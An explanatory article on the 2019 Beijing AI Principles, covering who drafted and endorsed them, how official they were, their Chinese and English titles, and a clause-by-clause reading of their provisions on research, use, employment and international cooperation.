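# The Beijing AI Principles of 2019 and their clause on general and superintelligent AI

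## What are the Beijing AI Principles, and what was the setting in 2019?

The Beijing AI Principles are fifteen short statements on how people should develop, use and govern artificial intelligence. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research institute, released them on 25 May 2019 with the endorsement of leading Chinese universities, state research institutes and an industry alliance. Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, led the drafting. Seven of the principles concern research and development, three concern use and five concern governance. Most cover topics that were already common in such lists, including privacy, fairness and safety, but the fifteenth encourages researchers to keep studying the possible dangers of augmented intelligence and of two technologies that nobody had built in 2019, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and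 superintelligence.

The drafters' English text, *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, has fewer than a thousand words and is not binding. Its preamble offers the principles "as an initiative", and none of the fifteen sets a deadline, names a penalty or assigns any authority to check compliance. The drafters usually use "should", but *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019), an English report by the state news agency Xinhua, uses "shall" in several of the same sentences, which makes them sound like law in a way the drafters' English does not support.

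The drafters and the Xinhua report of 26 May both date the unveiling to Saturday 25 May. The technology news site TechNode and the American think tank New America give 28 May, but that cannot be the date of the first release, because Xinhua had already reported it.

### AI principles as a kind of document

By 2019, "AI principles" were a familiar kind of document in which a company, a group of researchers or a body of governments published a list of values or commitments for AI, normally without legal force. TechNode's timeline lists twelve such statements and related initiatives between October 2017 and May 2019. Four texts are the most important for understanding where the Beijing list fits.

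The oldest of them came out of a January 2017 conference at Asilomar, California, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) contains twenty-three principles: five on research, thirteen on ethics and values, and five on what the participants called longer-term issues. The institute's web page is dated August 2017, but CSER (2017), a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk, described the principles on 31 January. Individuals sign the Asilomar list, and signing creates no enforceable duty.

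OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, published its Charter on 9 April 2018. The Charter set out how a single organisation intended to behave while trying to build AGI. In April 2026 the company's chief executive published a successor of sorts, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). In *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), heise online judged that the new statement gives less space to AGI and more to questions of power than the Charter did.

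Google published its principles on 7 June 2018 in response to an employee protest. Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments* reports that more than 4,000 employees had signed a letter against Project Maven, a military programme for analysing drone footage. The principles set out seven objectives for Google's AI work and four kinds of application that it would not pursue, including weapons. Google described the seven objectives as "concrete standards" that would govern its research and business decisions. This was a stronger commitment than most such lists contain, though Google remained the judge of whether it kept it.

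Governments were the last to issue AI principles. On 22 May 2019, three days before the Beijing release, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted five principles and five policy recommendations. Its 36 members and six other countries signed, according to OECD (2019). Agence Europe's *OECD adopts recommendation on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence* (2019) reports that the United States signed but China did not. A few weeks later, at the Osaka summit in June, the leaders of the G20, which includes China, welcomed AI principles drawn from the OECD's, according to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

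People already disagreed about whether documents of this kind had any effect. TechNode complained that all of them lacked technical detail on how to build systems that adhere to the stated values, and that the world had enough lists. The OECD defended its own principles by pointing to its older privacy guidelines, which also have no legal force but underlie many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia. A list of principles has effect when a legislature, a regulator or a company with something at stake takes it up, and the wording alone gives little indication of whether that will happen.

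### AGI, superintelligence and augmented intelligence

The Beijing text names all three and defines none of them, so a reader has to bring the meanings from elsewhere.

*Artificial general intelligence* is AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. An example would be a single system that could draft a contract, plan a chemistry experiment and teach itself an unfamiliar firm's bookkeeping. A program that plays Go better than any human doesn't qualify, because it can do nothing else.

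That is the loose sense, and more precise definitions use different tests. OpenAI's Charter uses an economic one, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a psychological one, an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper divides a standard model of human mental abilities into ten parts, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and makes each worth up to 10 points out of 100. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Newer models have overtaken both, but the zero illustrates a difference between the definitions. A system that did most paid work better than people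 but kept nothing it learned from one week to the next could be AGI by OpenAI's definition and would fall short of the paper's.

Some researchers would drop the idea altogether. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects both the well-educated adult and "any cognitive task that humans can do" as standards, arguing that human cognition is not general. It favours measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. So the drafters of 2019 used a word whose meaning specialists still contest seven years later. This does little harm in a clause that only encourages research, but it would matter a good deal in a rule that someone had to enforce.

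*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. The Go program doesn't qualify here either, because it surpasses people in only one field. A superintelligent system would outperform the best mathematicians, military planners, drug designers and negotiators. The line between AGI and superintelligence is not sharp. OpenAI's definition of AGI, which requires it to *outperform* people at most work, is already partway to superintelligence.

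*Augmented intelligence* is an odd term to list beside superintelligence as a source of risk, because it usually means something familiar and fairly benign, the combination of human and machine abilities so that people can do more. For example, a radiologist uses augmented intelligence when she reads scans with software that marks suspicious spots and then makes the diagnosis herself.

Chinese research of the period offers a possible answer. Zheng, Liu and Ren (2017), in *Hybrid-augmented intelligence*, argued that no machine could fully replace people, because so many human problems are uncertain and open-ended, and that AI should therefore be developed in combination with people. They described two forms. One keeps a human in the loop, as in the radiologist example. The other builds a model of human cognition into the machine-learning system itself, which goes well beyond giving a doctor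 software to consult. The national AI plan of the same year also included work on "brain-machine coordination" and a hope for hybrid systems whose learning and reflection would "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". The drafters may have had that programme in mind, which would help explain why the fifteenth principle lists the term alongside general AI and superintelligence, but the text does not confirm this.

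### The national plan and the founding of BAAI

Most Chinese AI policy of these years derives from that plan. The State Council, China's cabinet, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives its targets, which are set in three steps. By 2020, China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries and have a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan. By 2025, it was to achieve major breakthroughs in theory and have an industry worth more than 400 billion yuan. By 2030, it was to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation, with an industry worth more than a trillion yuan.

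The same schedule covered ethics. The State Council wanted the first ethical norms for AI, in some areas, by 2020, and the first AI laws and a capacity for "security assessment and control" by 2025. The concerns it listed were mostly immediate ones, such as jobs, privacy, social stability and international relations. Officials were to concentrate on employment in the near term and on social ethics in the long term. The plan also gave the Ministry of Science and Technology (the science ministry) an office to carry it out. Anyone in China who published AI principles in 2019 was therefore supplying something the central government had asked for, a year before the first deadline.

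On 14 November 2018, Beijing's city government and the science ministry announced the Zhiyuan Action Plan, a local programme for AI, and opened BAAI. *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean of Beijing Academy* (Deng, 2018) reports that the science minister, Wang Zhigang, and the mayor of Beijing, Chen Jining, attended, as did Huang, a Peking University computer scientist. *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (ChinAI, 2019), an issue of a newsletter on Chinese AI, lists the city's science and technology commission and the government of Haidian District as BAAI's founders and the ministry as a supporter.

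BAAI mainly did research, and ethics was a small part of its work. It describes itself as a non-profit institute for long-term work on the fundamentals of AI, and says it encourages scientists to explore a "no man's land" of hard basic problems. DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local* (2020) lists Peking and Tsinghua universities, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and companies such as Baidu, ByteDance and Xiaomi among BAAI's backers. The institute's largest early programme was to give stipends to 300 leading AI researchers over three years. By January 2020 it had admitted 65, only four of whom worked in the private sector. They could choose any project not on an unpublished list of excluded topics.

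The principles came from BAAI's Research Center for Artificial Intelligence Ethics and Safety, led by Yi Zeng, and appeared barely six months after the institute opened. Although BAAI's main business was to advance AI, it endorsed a call for research on what advanced AI might do.

### The weeks around the release

Several other texts came out within a month or so of the Beijing AI Principles, and their names are easy to mix up.

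| Date in 2019 | Text | Issuer | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–18 May | Beijing Consensus on AI and education | UNESCO conference in Beijing | Outcome document |
| 22 May | OECD Principles on AI | 42 countries | Five principles, five recommendations |
| 25 May | Beijing AI Principles | BAAI | Fifteen principles |
| 31 May | Joint Pledge on industry self-discipline | Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) | Draft of eighteen articles |
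| 17 June | National Governance Principles | Expert committee of the science ministry | Eight principles |

UNESCO's *Beijing Consensus on artificial intelligence and education* (2019) comes from the same city and month as BAAI's principles, but it is a separate document about schooling.

The Joint Pledge is more like the Beijing AI Principles. The AIIA issued the pledge, while a different industry alliance, AITISA, endorsed the Principles. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent belonged to both alliances. New America's *Translation* (2019) of the pledge calls the AIIA apparently "pseudo-official". A research academy under the industry ministry led the group that launched the AIIA in October 2017, and the alliance had more than 250 regular members. It invited comments on the draft pledge until 30 June.

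Much of the pledge overlaps with BAAI's list, including articles on fairness, transparency, privacy and the sharing of benefits. BAAI's principles state what researchers, users and governments in general should do, whereas the pledge is written in the first person plural, as commitments by the firms and institutes that would sign it. They would carry out ethical reviews, accept society's supervision and make sure that people could promptly take over a system before control was lost. The fourteenth article commits them to continued research on the potential risks of AI development but does not mention AGI or superintelligence.

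The National Governance Principles had the closest ties to the state. In March 2019 the science ministry set up the committee that wrote them, and in May the minister said publicly that its members were drafting, according to New America's *Translation* (2019) of the eight principles. BAAI therefore published the Beijing Principles while the national text was still being prepared. Huang Tiejun and Yi Zeng, who were involved in the Beijing effort, also sat on the seven-member national committee.

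## Who wrote and endorsed them, and how official were they?

The main accounts name only one drafter of the Beijing AI Principles, Yi Zeng. *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* credits Zeng with leading the development of the text and BAAI with leading its release, and lists organisations that endorsed it on the same day. Many reports from 2019 confused these roles. Some described endorsers as authors, and one said the government had ordered the work.

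### Yi Zeng and the drafting

Zeng was a computer scientist who worked on brain-inspired AI, which uses the architecture of the brain as a model for designing neural networks. In December 2018, *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018) compared the lists of AI principles then in circulation, so Zeng already knew the competing documents well when he led the writing of a new one. He gave three affiliations in the paper. Two were scientific posts, at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and at the academy's university. The third was the Berggruen Institute China Center at Peking University, which opened that year with AI ethics as one of its main subjects.

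He also had a connection to the government through his seat on the science ministry's expert committee. If he joined when the ministry set up the committee in March 2019, he was helping to prepare the national principles while finishing BAAI's.

Xinhua called Zeng "BAAI director", which overstates his position. He directed BAAI's centre for ethics and safety, while Huang Tiejun was dean of the whole institute.

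The other participants are harder to identify. Danit Gal, an adviser to a United Nations panel on digital cooperation, wrote for Nesta, a British innovation foundation, that BAAI drafted the principles "in a multi-stakeholder consultative process", and called Zeng "one of the drafters". Arcesati (2021), in *Lofty Principles, Conflicting Interests*, a study for the Berlin research institute MERICS, similarly describes universities and companies deliberating under BAAI's leadership. Neither writer names any other participant. Arcesati's only citation for this description is the principles themselves, which don't describe how BAAI wrote them.

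Some consultation is still likely, because universities and research institutes would hardly have endorsed a text they had not seen. But approving a draft is a much smaller contribution than writing it, and no one has documented a change that an outside body asked for. The principles' reference to a philosophy of "Optimizing Symbiosis" does point to Zeng personally. According to Gal, Zeng explained it as the Chinese idea of harmony, with living things evolving together instead of competing. He also led the writing of a separate list based on the same idea, the Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles.

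### The endorsers

The Beijing AI Principles list five endorsers, which are Peking University, Tsinghua University, the Institute of Automation and the Institute of Computing Technology of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and an industry alliance, AITISA. The list introduces the universities and institutes with "e.g." and ends with "etc.", so there may have been others. Xinhua reported a day after the event that the same four academic bodies and an "AI industrial league", presumably AITISA, had unveiled the principles jointly with BAAI.

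These endorsers already had ties to BAAI or Zeng, so their support was not independent. Peking University, Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences were among BAAI's original backers, and the Institute of Automation employed Zeng. Their endorsement showed that BAAI's partners would publicly support its work, which had some value because these institutions trained and employed many of the field's leading researchers. But it is weak evidence that Chinese scientists in general had examined the fifteen principles and agreed with them.

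| Organisation | Documented connection with the principles |
|---|---|
| BAAI | Produced the text at Zeng's ethics centre and led the release |
| Institute of Automation | Endorsed the text; employed Zeng |
| Institute of Computing Technology | Endorsed the text |
| Peking University | Endorsed the text; backed BAAI; employed Huang |
| Tsinghua University | Endorsed the text; backed BAAI |
| AITISA | Endorsed the text |
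| Baidu | Belonged to AITISA; backed BAAI |
| Alibaba and Tencent | Belonged to AITISA |
| Science ministry and Beijing city government | Backed BAAI |
| State Council | None |

### Did Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent sign?

Much of the foreign coverage gave China's three big internet companies a larger role than the table shows. The confusion may have begun with Xinhua, whose report opens by saying that "a group of leading institutes and companies" published the standards. Its next sentence is more exact and mentions the three companies only when describing the league, as "involving firms like Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent".

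Other outlets did not mention the league. TechNode wrote that the principles were "endorsed by" the academic bodies and "companies such as Baidu, Alibaba, and Tencent". Digital Watch's *Chinese institutes and companies launch Beijing AI Principles* also lists the three companies individually as endorsers. Hannover Messe, the German industrial fair, wrote on its website that the universities, the institutes and all three companies had been involved in drafting the principles, citing MIT Technology Review. Packt Hub, a technology news site, wrote that BAAI had developed the principles "in collaboration with" the universities and institutes.

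The drafters' own account supports none of this about the companies. It records that an alliance endorsed the principles, which an alliance can do without each member signing them. The AIIA's draft pledge, by contrast, was for individual firms and institutes to sign.

Baidu and Tencent also spoke about AI ethics on their own behalf. Baidu's chief executive presented the company's AI principles at a conference in May 2018. In March 2019, Gal reports, the heads of both companies submitted proposals on AI ethics during the annual meetings of China's legislature and its political advisory body. No comparable statement connects either company with the Beijing AI Principles.

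The "etc." in the drafters' list leaves open the possibility that a company signed. Unlike Alibaba and Tencent, Baidu was also a founding member of BAAI, as Arcesati notes, so someone there may well have commented on a draft. The evidence supports only the claim that all three companies belonged to an alliance that endorsed the principles. A critic who wants to hold Tencent to a promise about privacy would do better to cite the principles that Tencent put forward in its own name in 2018.

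### The two release dates

TechNode and New America date the release to Tuesday 28 May, three days after the real one, and neither explains why.

The most likely explanation is that the English text, or news of it, reached foreign readers on the Tuesday. Both outlets write in English for readers outside China, and TechNode treated BAAI's decision to publish in English as significant. China Daily's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for intl cooperation* (2019) is dated 28 May at the top of the web page, but the article gives 25 May as the date of the unveiling. A writer could easily mistake the date of a page like this for the date of the event.

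### How official was the document?

The Beijing AI Principles had no legal force. BAAI is a research institute with no power to make rules, and no body with that power adopted the principles. Their political standing is harder to judge, because the state funded much of the research environment in which the drafters worked.

Hannover Messe made the strongest claim, reporting that the science ministry and the Beijing city government had "commissioned" the researchers to publish a code of ethics. It took its list of drafters from an MIT Technology Review report, but that report, in the passage reposted by the website EISMD, calls BAAI only "an organization backed by" the ministry and the city. Funding and supporting an institute is not the same as ordering a text from it, and no other account mentions an order. Gal's essay blurs this distinction to a lesser degree, describing the principles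 themselves, and not just the institute, as "backed by the Ministry of Science and Technology" and counting them among documents from bodies discussing AI ethics in a "formal, government-endorsed capacity".

TechNode was more careful. It pointed out that the State Council had neither written nor endorsed the principles, but inferred that the ministry, as BAAI's backer, had "very likely" approved them for publication. The inference is reasonable. The ministry had helped to launch BAAI only six months earlier, and two people from BAAI sat on the ministry's expert committee. The institute would have been very unlikely to publish on this subject, in English and with Xinhua in attendance, if the ministry had objected.

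The principles also use the government's language. The preamble offers them in support of "a community of common destiny", a slogan of Xi Jinping's foreign policy, and the National Governance Principles use almost the same phrase. But Chinese academics often write this way without being told to, so the phrase is poor evidence of formal clearance.

Even if the ministry did approve the text, its approval may have meant little more than that it did not object. The ministry's later conduct suggests that it did not regard BAAI's list as its own. Three weeks after the release, its expert committee issued the National Governance Principles, which Arcesati calls the most official formulation of China's approach to AI ethics up to 2021. When vice-minister Li Meng spoke at the opening of BAAI's annual conference in October 2019, Li cited the National Governance Principles as the expression of China's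 basic attitude to responsible AI, according to Huanqiu's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿* (2019). If the ministry had considered the Beijing AI Principles a statement of national policy, BAAI's conference would have been the natural place to say so.

TechNode also called the document "the first public sector declaration of AI principles to come out of China". Whether that is true depends on what counts as a declaration. In 2018 the Chinese Electronics Standards Institute, a government-affiliated body, published a white paper on AI standards that recommended three ethical considerations: human interest, liability, and consistency between rights and responsibilities. That paper was mainly technical, so the Beijing text may still be the first stand-alone list of principles from China's public sector. DigiChina more cautiously placed the Beijing text "among the first guidelines" from a government-backed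 organisation in China.

The principles are best described as the work of a state-backed institute, probably written with the ministry's knowledge but not adopted by any state authority. Citing them as Chinese government policy would be a mistake, as would treating them as the work of an independent pressure group. They fit Arcesati's general description of the Chinese debate, in which many parties take part within strict limits set by the party-state.

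### "Beijing" and "consensus"

The title made the document look more official than it was. Journalists often use a capital's name to mean the national government, and MIT Technology Review did so in its first sentence, which suggested that the code might signal "a willingness from Beijing to rethink how it uses the technology". A commenter on GreaterWrong, a website that carries discussions of AI safety, explained to readers who had not opened Xinhua's article that "Beijing" here meant a group of institutes and companies, most of them located in the city, rather than the national government.

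The correction is right about who issued the text, but it makes the connection with government sound more accidental than it was. Beijing's city government had helped found BAAI, so it had an interest in having the city's name on such a document.

Chinese accounts call the document 人工智能北京共识, literally "Beijing Consensus on Artificial Intelligence". 共识 means a view that several parties have come to share. The usual word for principles is 原则, which the science ministry's committee used in the title of its own list in June. The Chinese title therefore presents BAAI's text as something a group of institutions had agreed on, which suits a document with a signing ceremony and no legal force. In English it is called a set of principles, like the lists from Asilomar, Google and the OECD.

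The drafters have not explained the change. They may have wanted the English title to match those of the foreign documents they hoped theirs would join. Zeng told Xinhua that the principles reflected a "willingness to create a dialogue with the international society". They may also have wanted to avoid the phrase "Beijing Consensus", which foreign commentators had used since the 2000s for China's model of state-led economic growth.

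The Chinese title of the Beijing AI Principles is easy to confuse with that of UNESCO's *人工智能与教育北京共识* (2019), which came out the same month and adds only the words "and education". Participants from more than 100 member states, including 50 ministers and vice-ministers, adopted the UNESCO text, so "consensus" there meant an agreement among governments as well as experts. BAAI's consensus was among a handful of Chinese institutions, most of them already its partners.

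The difference in title does not seem to extend to the principles themselves. The blogger greentfrapp (2019), who made notes on the Chinese original two weeks after the release in *Beijing's AI Principles*, found no significant difference between it and the English apart from some mistranslations. The blogger also took the official English version as a sign that BAAI was writing for an international audience, and wondered whether the drafters had not put extensive effort into the text, given its brief presentation and general language.

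## What do the clauses on research, use and governance ask for?

Each of the first fourteen Beijing AI Principles has a short title and one to three sentences, most of them in the passive voice. *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* typically uses phrases such as "continuous efforts should be made" and "measures should be taken" without specifying who should act. Only two of the fourteen name the people who should act. "Be Responsible" addresses researchers and developers, and "Use Wisely and Properly" addresses users. Readers have to infer the addressee of the other twelve from context.

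The strength of the wording also varies. The drafters usually write "should", but in places they ask people only to "encourage" something or to "actively consider" it. A ministry could meet the second request by considering a policy revision and then deciding against it. Even "should" is often qualified. Four of the fourteen principles use "sufficient" or "sufficiently" without indicating how much is enough.

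In the table, "implied" means that the drafters do not name the party.

| Principle | Who should act | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Do Good | Developers (implied) | "should" |
| For Humanity | Developers and users (implied) | "should", with one "should not" |
| Be Responsible | Researchers and developers | "should" |
| Control Risks | Developers and operators (implied) | "should" |
| Be Ethical | Developers (implied) | "should", then a list of what this "may include" |
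| Be Diverse and Inclusive | Developers (implied) | "should" |
| Open and Share | Companies, institutes and the state (implied) | "encouraged" |
| Use Wisely and Properly | Users | "should" |
| Informed-consent | Developers and operators (implied) | "should" |
| Education and Training | Employers, schools and the state (implied) | "should be able to receive" |
| Optimizing Employment | Employers and the state (implied) | "attitude should be taken"; new forms of work "encouraged" |
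| Harmony and Cooperation | Anyone involved in governance (implied) | "should be actively developed" |
| Adaptation and Moderation | Regulators and authors of principles (implied) | "actively considered"; "should match" |
| Subdivision and Implementation | Regulators and professional bodies (implied) | "actively considered"; "actively promoted" |

### The purpose in the preamble

Before the list begins, the drafters state its purpose, calling for the healthy development of AI "to support the construction of a community of common destiny" and for AI that benefits "mankind and nature". "Community of common destiny" translates Xi Jinping's slogan 人类命运共同体, the idea that all countries share one future and should therefore pool their gains and face dangers together. Other official translations are less solemn. The English text of the National Governance Principles on the website of the Chinese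 Academy of Sciences (2019) uses "human community with a shared future", and Xinhua's *AI+ International Cooperation Initiative* (2025), a Chinese proposal on AI and development, uses "a community with a shared future for humanity".

The slogan about humanity's common future adds no duty, though it helps explain why the drafters so often mention sharing benefits between regions and cooperating across borders. It would not settle a hard case, because a laboratory could cite it in favour of either publishing or withholding a powerful model.

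Nature comes up again in "Do Good" and "Adaptation and Moderation", and Yi Zeng, the lead drafter, seems to have meant these references seriously. His slides for a November 2020 talk, *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, 2020), place schools of thought about AI on a range from human-centred to centred on ecology or the cosmos, and list the Beijing AI Principles under "AI for Sustainable Development". The principles give developers no guidance for cases where the interests of people and nature conflict, such as when training a useful model takes a lot of electricity.

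### Research and development

"Do Good", the most general of the seven research principles, is that AI should promote the progress of society and civilisation, support sustainable development, and benefit "all mankind and the environment". No product benefits everyone, so this can only be a goal to work towards.

"For Humanity" is more specific. Research should conform to human values and the overall interests of mankind, and should "sufficiently" respect privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy and rights. The clause also contains the only flat prohibition among the fourteen, in ungrammatical English: "AI should not be used to against, utilize or harm human beings." The Xinhua report carried by China Daily corrects the grammar to "counter, use, or harm", but the meaning is no clearer. The drafters probably meant "exploit" rather than "use", since every employer uses people in some sense. The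 ban on harm has no exceptions and, read strictly, would rule out AI-guided weapons. But the principles never mention weapons, so the drafters probably didn't intend to take a position on them.

Zeng later noted in his slides that very few AI applications have an end date announced before launch, and he treated announcing one as a way of practising "For Human". His example was the use of AI against COVID-19, where a tracing app with a published end date would qualify. The slides also summarise a survey of 1,137 people from every Chinese province and ten other countries. Respondents still thought privacy mattered in the pandemic, but they were more willing to allow access to their facial data when security concerns were pressing. What counts as "sufficient" respect for privacy therefore depends on the circumstances, and the principle sets no fixed minimum.

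Under "Be Responsible", researchers and developers should consider the ethical, legal and social risks of their products and "take concrete actions to reduce and avoid them". The second half matters more, because a company could consider the risks without changing its product. A case from Zeng's 2020 talk shows what the principle might require. A planning algorithm for food delivery held every rider to the pace of the fastest and docked the pay of those who fell behind, which pushed riders to break traffic rules and risk their lives. A developer who took the principle seriously would look for that effect before launch and build in a limit on speed, even if deliveries took longer.

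"Control Risks", the engineering principle, calls for continuous work on the maturity, robustness, reliability and controllability of AI systems. A robust system keeps working when conditions differ from those in testing, and people can stop or correct a controllable one. The work should protect the data, the system and its surroundings. The principle sets no minimum reliability for release, so a developer could keep selling a dangerous product while improving it.

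Under "Be Ethical", developers should design systems to be trustworthy. The drafters say this "may include" making them fairer, less discriminatory, and more transparent, explainable, predictable, traceable, auditable and accountable. Traceability and auditability are the most practical items, because they let someone reconstruct which data and which version of the software led to a decision. Without records of these, an injured person can hardly prove anything. But the items are suggestions, and nobody has the job of auditing. This part of the principles is also the least original. *From What to How* (2019), a review of tools for putting AI ethics into practice, found that the Beijing principles resembled the common framework of other recent lists.

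Under "Be Diverse and Inclusive", developers should design AI to benefit as many people as possible, especially those whom AI applications would otherwise neglect. A speech-recognition company that followed this principle would collect recordings from elderly speakers of rural dialects as well as from young speakers of standard Mandarin, even though the dialect speakers might bring in little money.

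### Open platforms and data monopolies

The last research principle, "Open and Share", encourages people to set up open AI platforms "to avoid data/platform monopolies", to spread the benefits of AI and to give regions and industries equal opportunities. An open platform is a shared collection of tools, data or trained models that outside developers can build on. A small firm in a poor province could adapt a speech model from such a platform to the local dialect instead of recording thousands of hours of speech.

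The worry about monopolies is that a company with more data can build a better product, which attracts more users, who supply more data. Rivals who start later may never catch up. Sharing data or models weakens this advantage because latecomers no longer have to collect all the data themselves.

However, an open platform still has an owner. If a large company runs the platform on which everyone else builds, smaller developers come to depend on its prices and rules, which may create the platform monopoly that the drafters wanted to avoid. The distinction mattered in practice in China, where the science ministry had a programme of "Open Innovation Platforms" that Zeng's slides list among the ways of grounding AI principles in practice. A useful rule would have to cover who controls a platform and whether developers can take their data elsewhere, and "Open and Share" does neither.

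It is also the only research principle that the drafters merely encourage, although the largest companies would have to give up more to follow it than to follow any other. The softer verb made the principle easy for Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent to accept, but there is no evidence that they asked for it.

### Use, consent and revocation

Under the first of the three principles on use, users should have the knowledge and ability to run a system as its designers intended, and should understand its possible effects well enough to avoid misuse. This is reasonable for a pilot or a radiologist, but it is a lot to ask of someone who has downloaded a shopping app, since even engineers often cannot explain a particular output of a large neural network. The principle makes more sense if developers also have a duty to explain their products, but the drafters list transparency among the things that ethical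 design "may include".

"Informed-consent" comes from medicine, where a doctor explains a treatment and the patient agrees or refuses. Under this clause, all "stakeholders of AI systems" should give sufficient informed consent about a system's effect on their rights and interests. The blogger greentfrapp took this to mean that stakeholders should both know about the impacts and consent to them. That rule is very broad, since the stakeholders of a self-driving car include every pedestrian on its route, and nobody can ask each of them for permission.

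The second sentence is the most concrete request in the list: "When unexpected circumstances occur, reasonable data and service revocation mechanisms should be established". These mechanisms are meant to protect users' rights and interests. Revoking data would mean withdrawing permission to hold or use it, after which the company stops using it and deletes it. Revoking a service would mean that a person can leave the system, or that the operator can withdraw it altogether, without the person losing something essential.

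Revoking data is much harder in practice than it looks. A company can erase a customer's record from a database in seconds, but a model already trained on that record may keep some trace of it. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the record, which can be very expensive. The Principles don't specify whether a "reasonable" mechanism requires this or only keeps the record out of the next version, so whoever builds the mechanism has to decide. They also call for the mechanism to be set up when the unexpected happens, which is too late to design one. The sensible reading is that operators should have it ready in advance.

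Three weeks later, the science ministry's committee included a mechanism for revoking data authorisation in its National Governance Principles, along with a warning about data and platform monopolies. The overlap is unsurprising because the two groups shared members, but it suggests that the committee's members considered these ideas suitable for official policy, not peculiar to BAAI.

Under "Education and Training", the last principle in the group, stakeholders should be able to get help adapting to AI "in psychological, emotional and technical aspects". A retraining course for bank clerks would cover the technical part. The emotional part might mean support for people who feel a machine has made their skills worthless, or advice for those who grow attached to a chatbot. The principle does not specify who should provide or pay for this help.

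### Employment

Under the first governance principle, "Optimizing Employment", people should take an "inclusive" attitude towards the possible effects of AI on jobs and a "cautious" one towards promoting applications that may have "huge impacts" on them. "Inclusive" probably stands for 包容, which can also mean tolerant. On that reading, the two attitudes are compatible, and society should accept that AI will change work but not rush to spread the applications that would change it most.

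The caution applies to the *promotion* of applications, which leaves developers free to invent and test them. A company could build a driverless lorry and try it on a closed road. The principle would become relevant when the company, or a provincial government subsidising it, wanted to put such lorries on every motorway, threatening long-distance drivers' jobs. Caution might then mean introducing the lorries slowly, retraining drivers before they arrive, or waiting. Each option would have different winners and losers, and a government could choose any of them and say that it had followed the principle.

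The drafters also encourage experiments with "Human-AI coordination" and with new kinds of work that make the most of human strengths, in line with earlier Chinese research on hybrid-augmented intelligence. But the principle does not cover compensation, unemployment insurance or workers' right to be heard before an employer automates their jobs. It also barely covers jobs that survive but get worse, such as those of the delivery riders in Zeng's example, whose work became more dangerous because of the algorithm.

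### The "malicious AI race"

"Harmony and Cooperation" calls for a global system of AI governance that crosses disciplines, sectors, organisations and regions. The system is meant "to avoid malicious AI race", to share experience of governing AI, and to deal jointly with AI's effects.

The Beijing AI Principles do not explain what makes a race malicious. The phrase may refer to a competition to build AI weapons, or to one in which developers neglect safety for fear of falling behind. The Asilomar principles of 2017 address these separately, with one principle against an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons and another asking teams to cooperate so that they do not cut corners on safety. The Beijing wording could cover both, but it does not commit endorsers to either reading.

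The word "malicious" also leaves room for ordinary competition. This suited a Chinese institute, since a principle against all AI races would have been hard to reconcile with the national plan's goal of world leadership by 2030. But hardly anyone in a race thinks of their own part in it as malicious. A government that speeds up its military AI programme normally believes it is responding to a rival, and the rival believes the same. Each could sincerely endorse the Beijing clause and conclude that only the other side was breaking it.

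A defender of the clause could reply that the drafters ask everyone to cooperate, and that if enough parties did so, the race would slow down no matter who had started it. Zeng took this view in 2019, when he told Xinhua that the development of AI was "a common challenge for all humanity". But cooperation needs some trust to begin with. *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020), which Zeng co-wrote, names mistrust between cultures among the main obstacles, along with the practical difficulty of coordinating across distant places. The clause would be stronger if it named a modest first step that rivals could take without much trust, such as exchanging accident reports.

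### "Optimizing Symbiosis"

The same principle says that people should cope with the impact of AI "with the philosophy of 'Optimizing Symbiosis'". In biology, symbiosis is a close association between different species, such as the fungus and alga that form a lichen. The drafters do not explain what they mean by the term. The best guide is still Gal's essay for Nesta, which includes Zeng's explanation of it as harmony among living things. Gal adds that the idea is especially relevant to relations between people and machines.

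In his 2020 talk, Zeng traced the idea of harmony to Confucian thought of about 500 BCE and quoted 和衷共济, an old phrase about working together with one heart to get through difficulties. He said harmony begins with the self, the family and the government, then extends to races and countries, and finally to humans and AI. He also compared it with the Japanese concept of *wa* and the African philosophy of ubuntu, so he did not regard it as exclusively Chinese. His motto, "Be in Harmony, yet be different!", echoes a saying of Confucius and implies that harmony doesn't require everyone to agree.

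It is unclear who is meant to live in symbiosis with whom. Gal's account suggests humans and machines. Zeng's remarks at the release, reported by China Daily, suggest people, since he hoped that cooperation among "organizations, institutions, and countries" would achieve "harmony and optimal symbiosis". The phrase appears in a principle about cooperation across organisations and regions, which supports the second reading.

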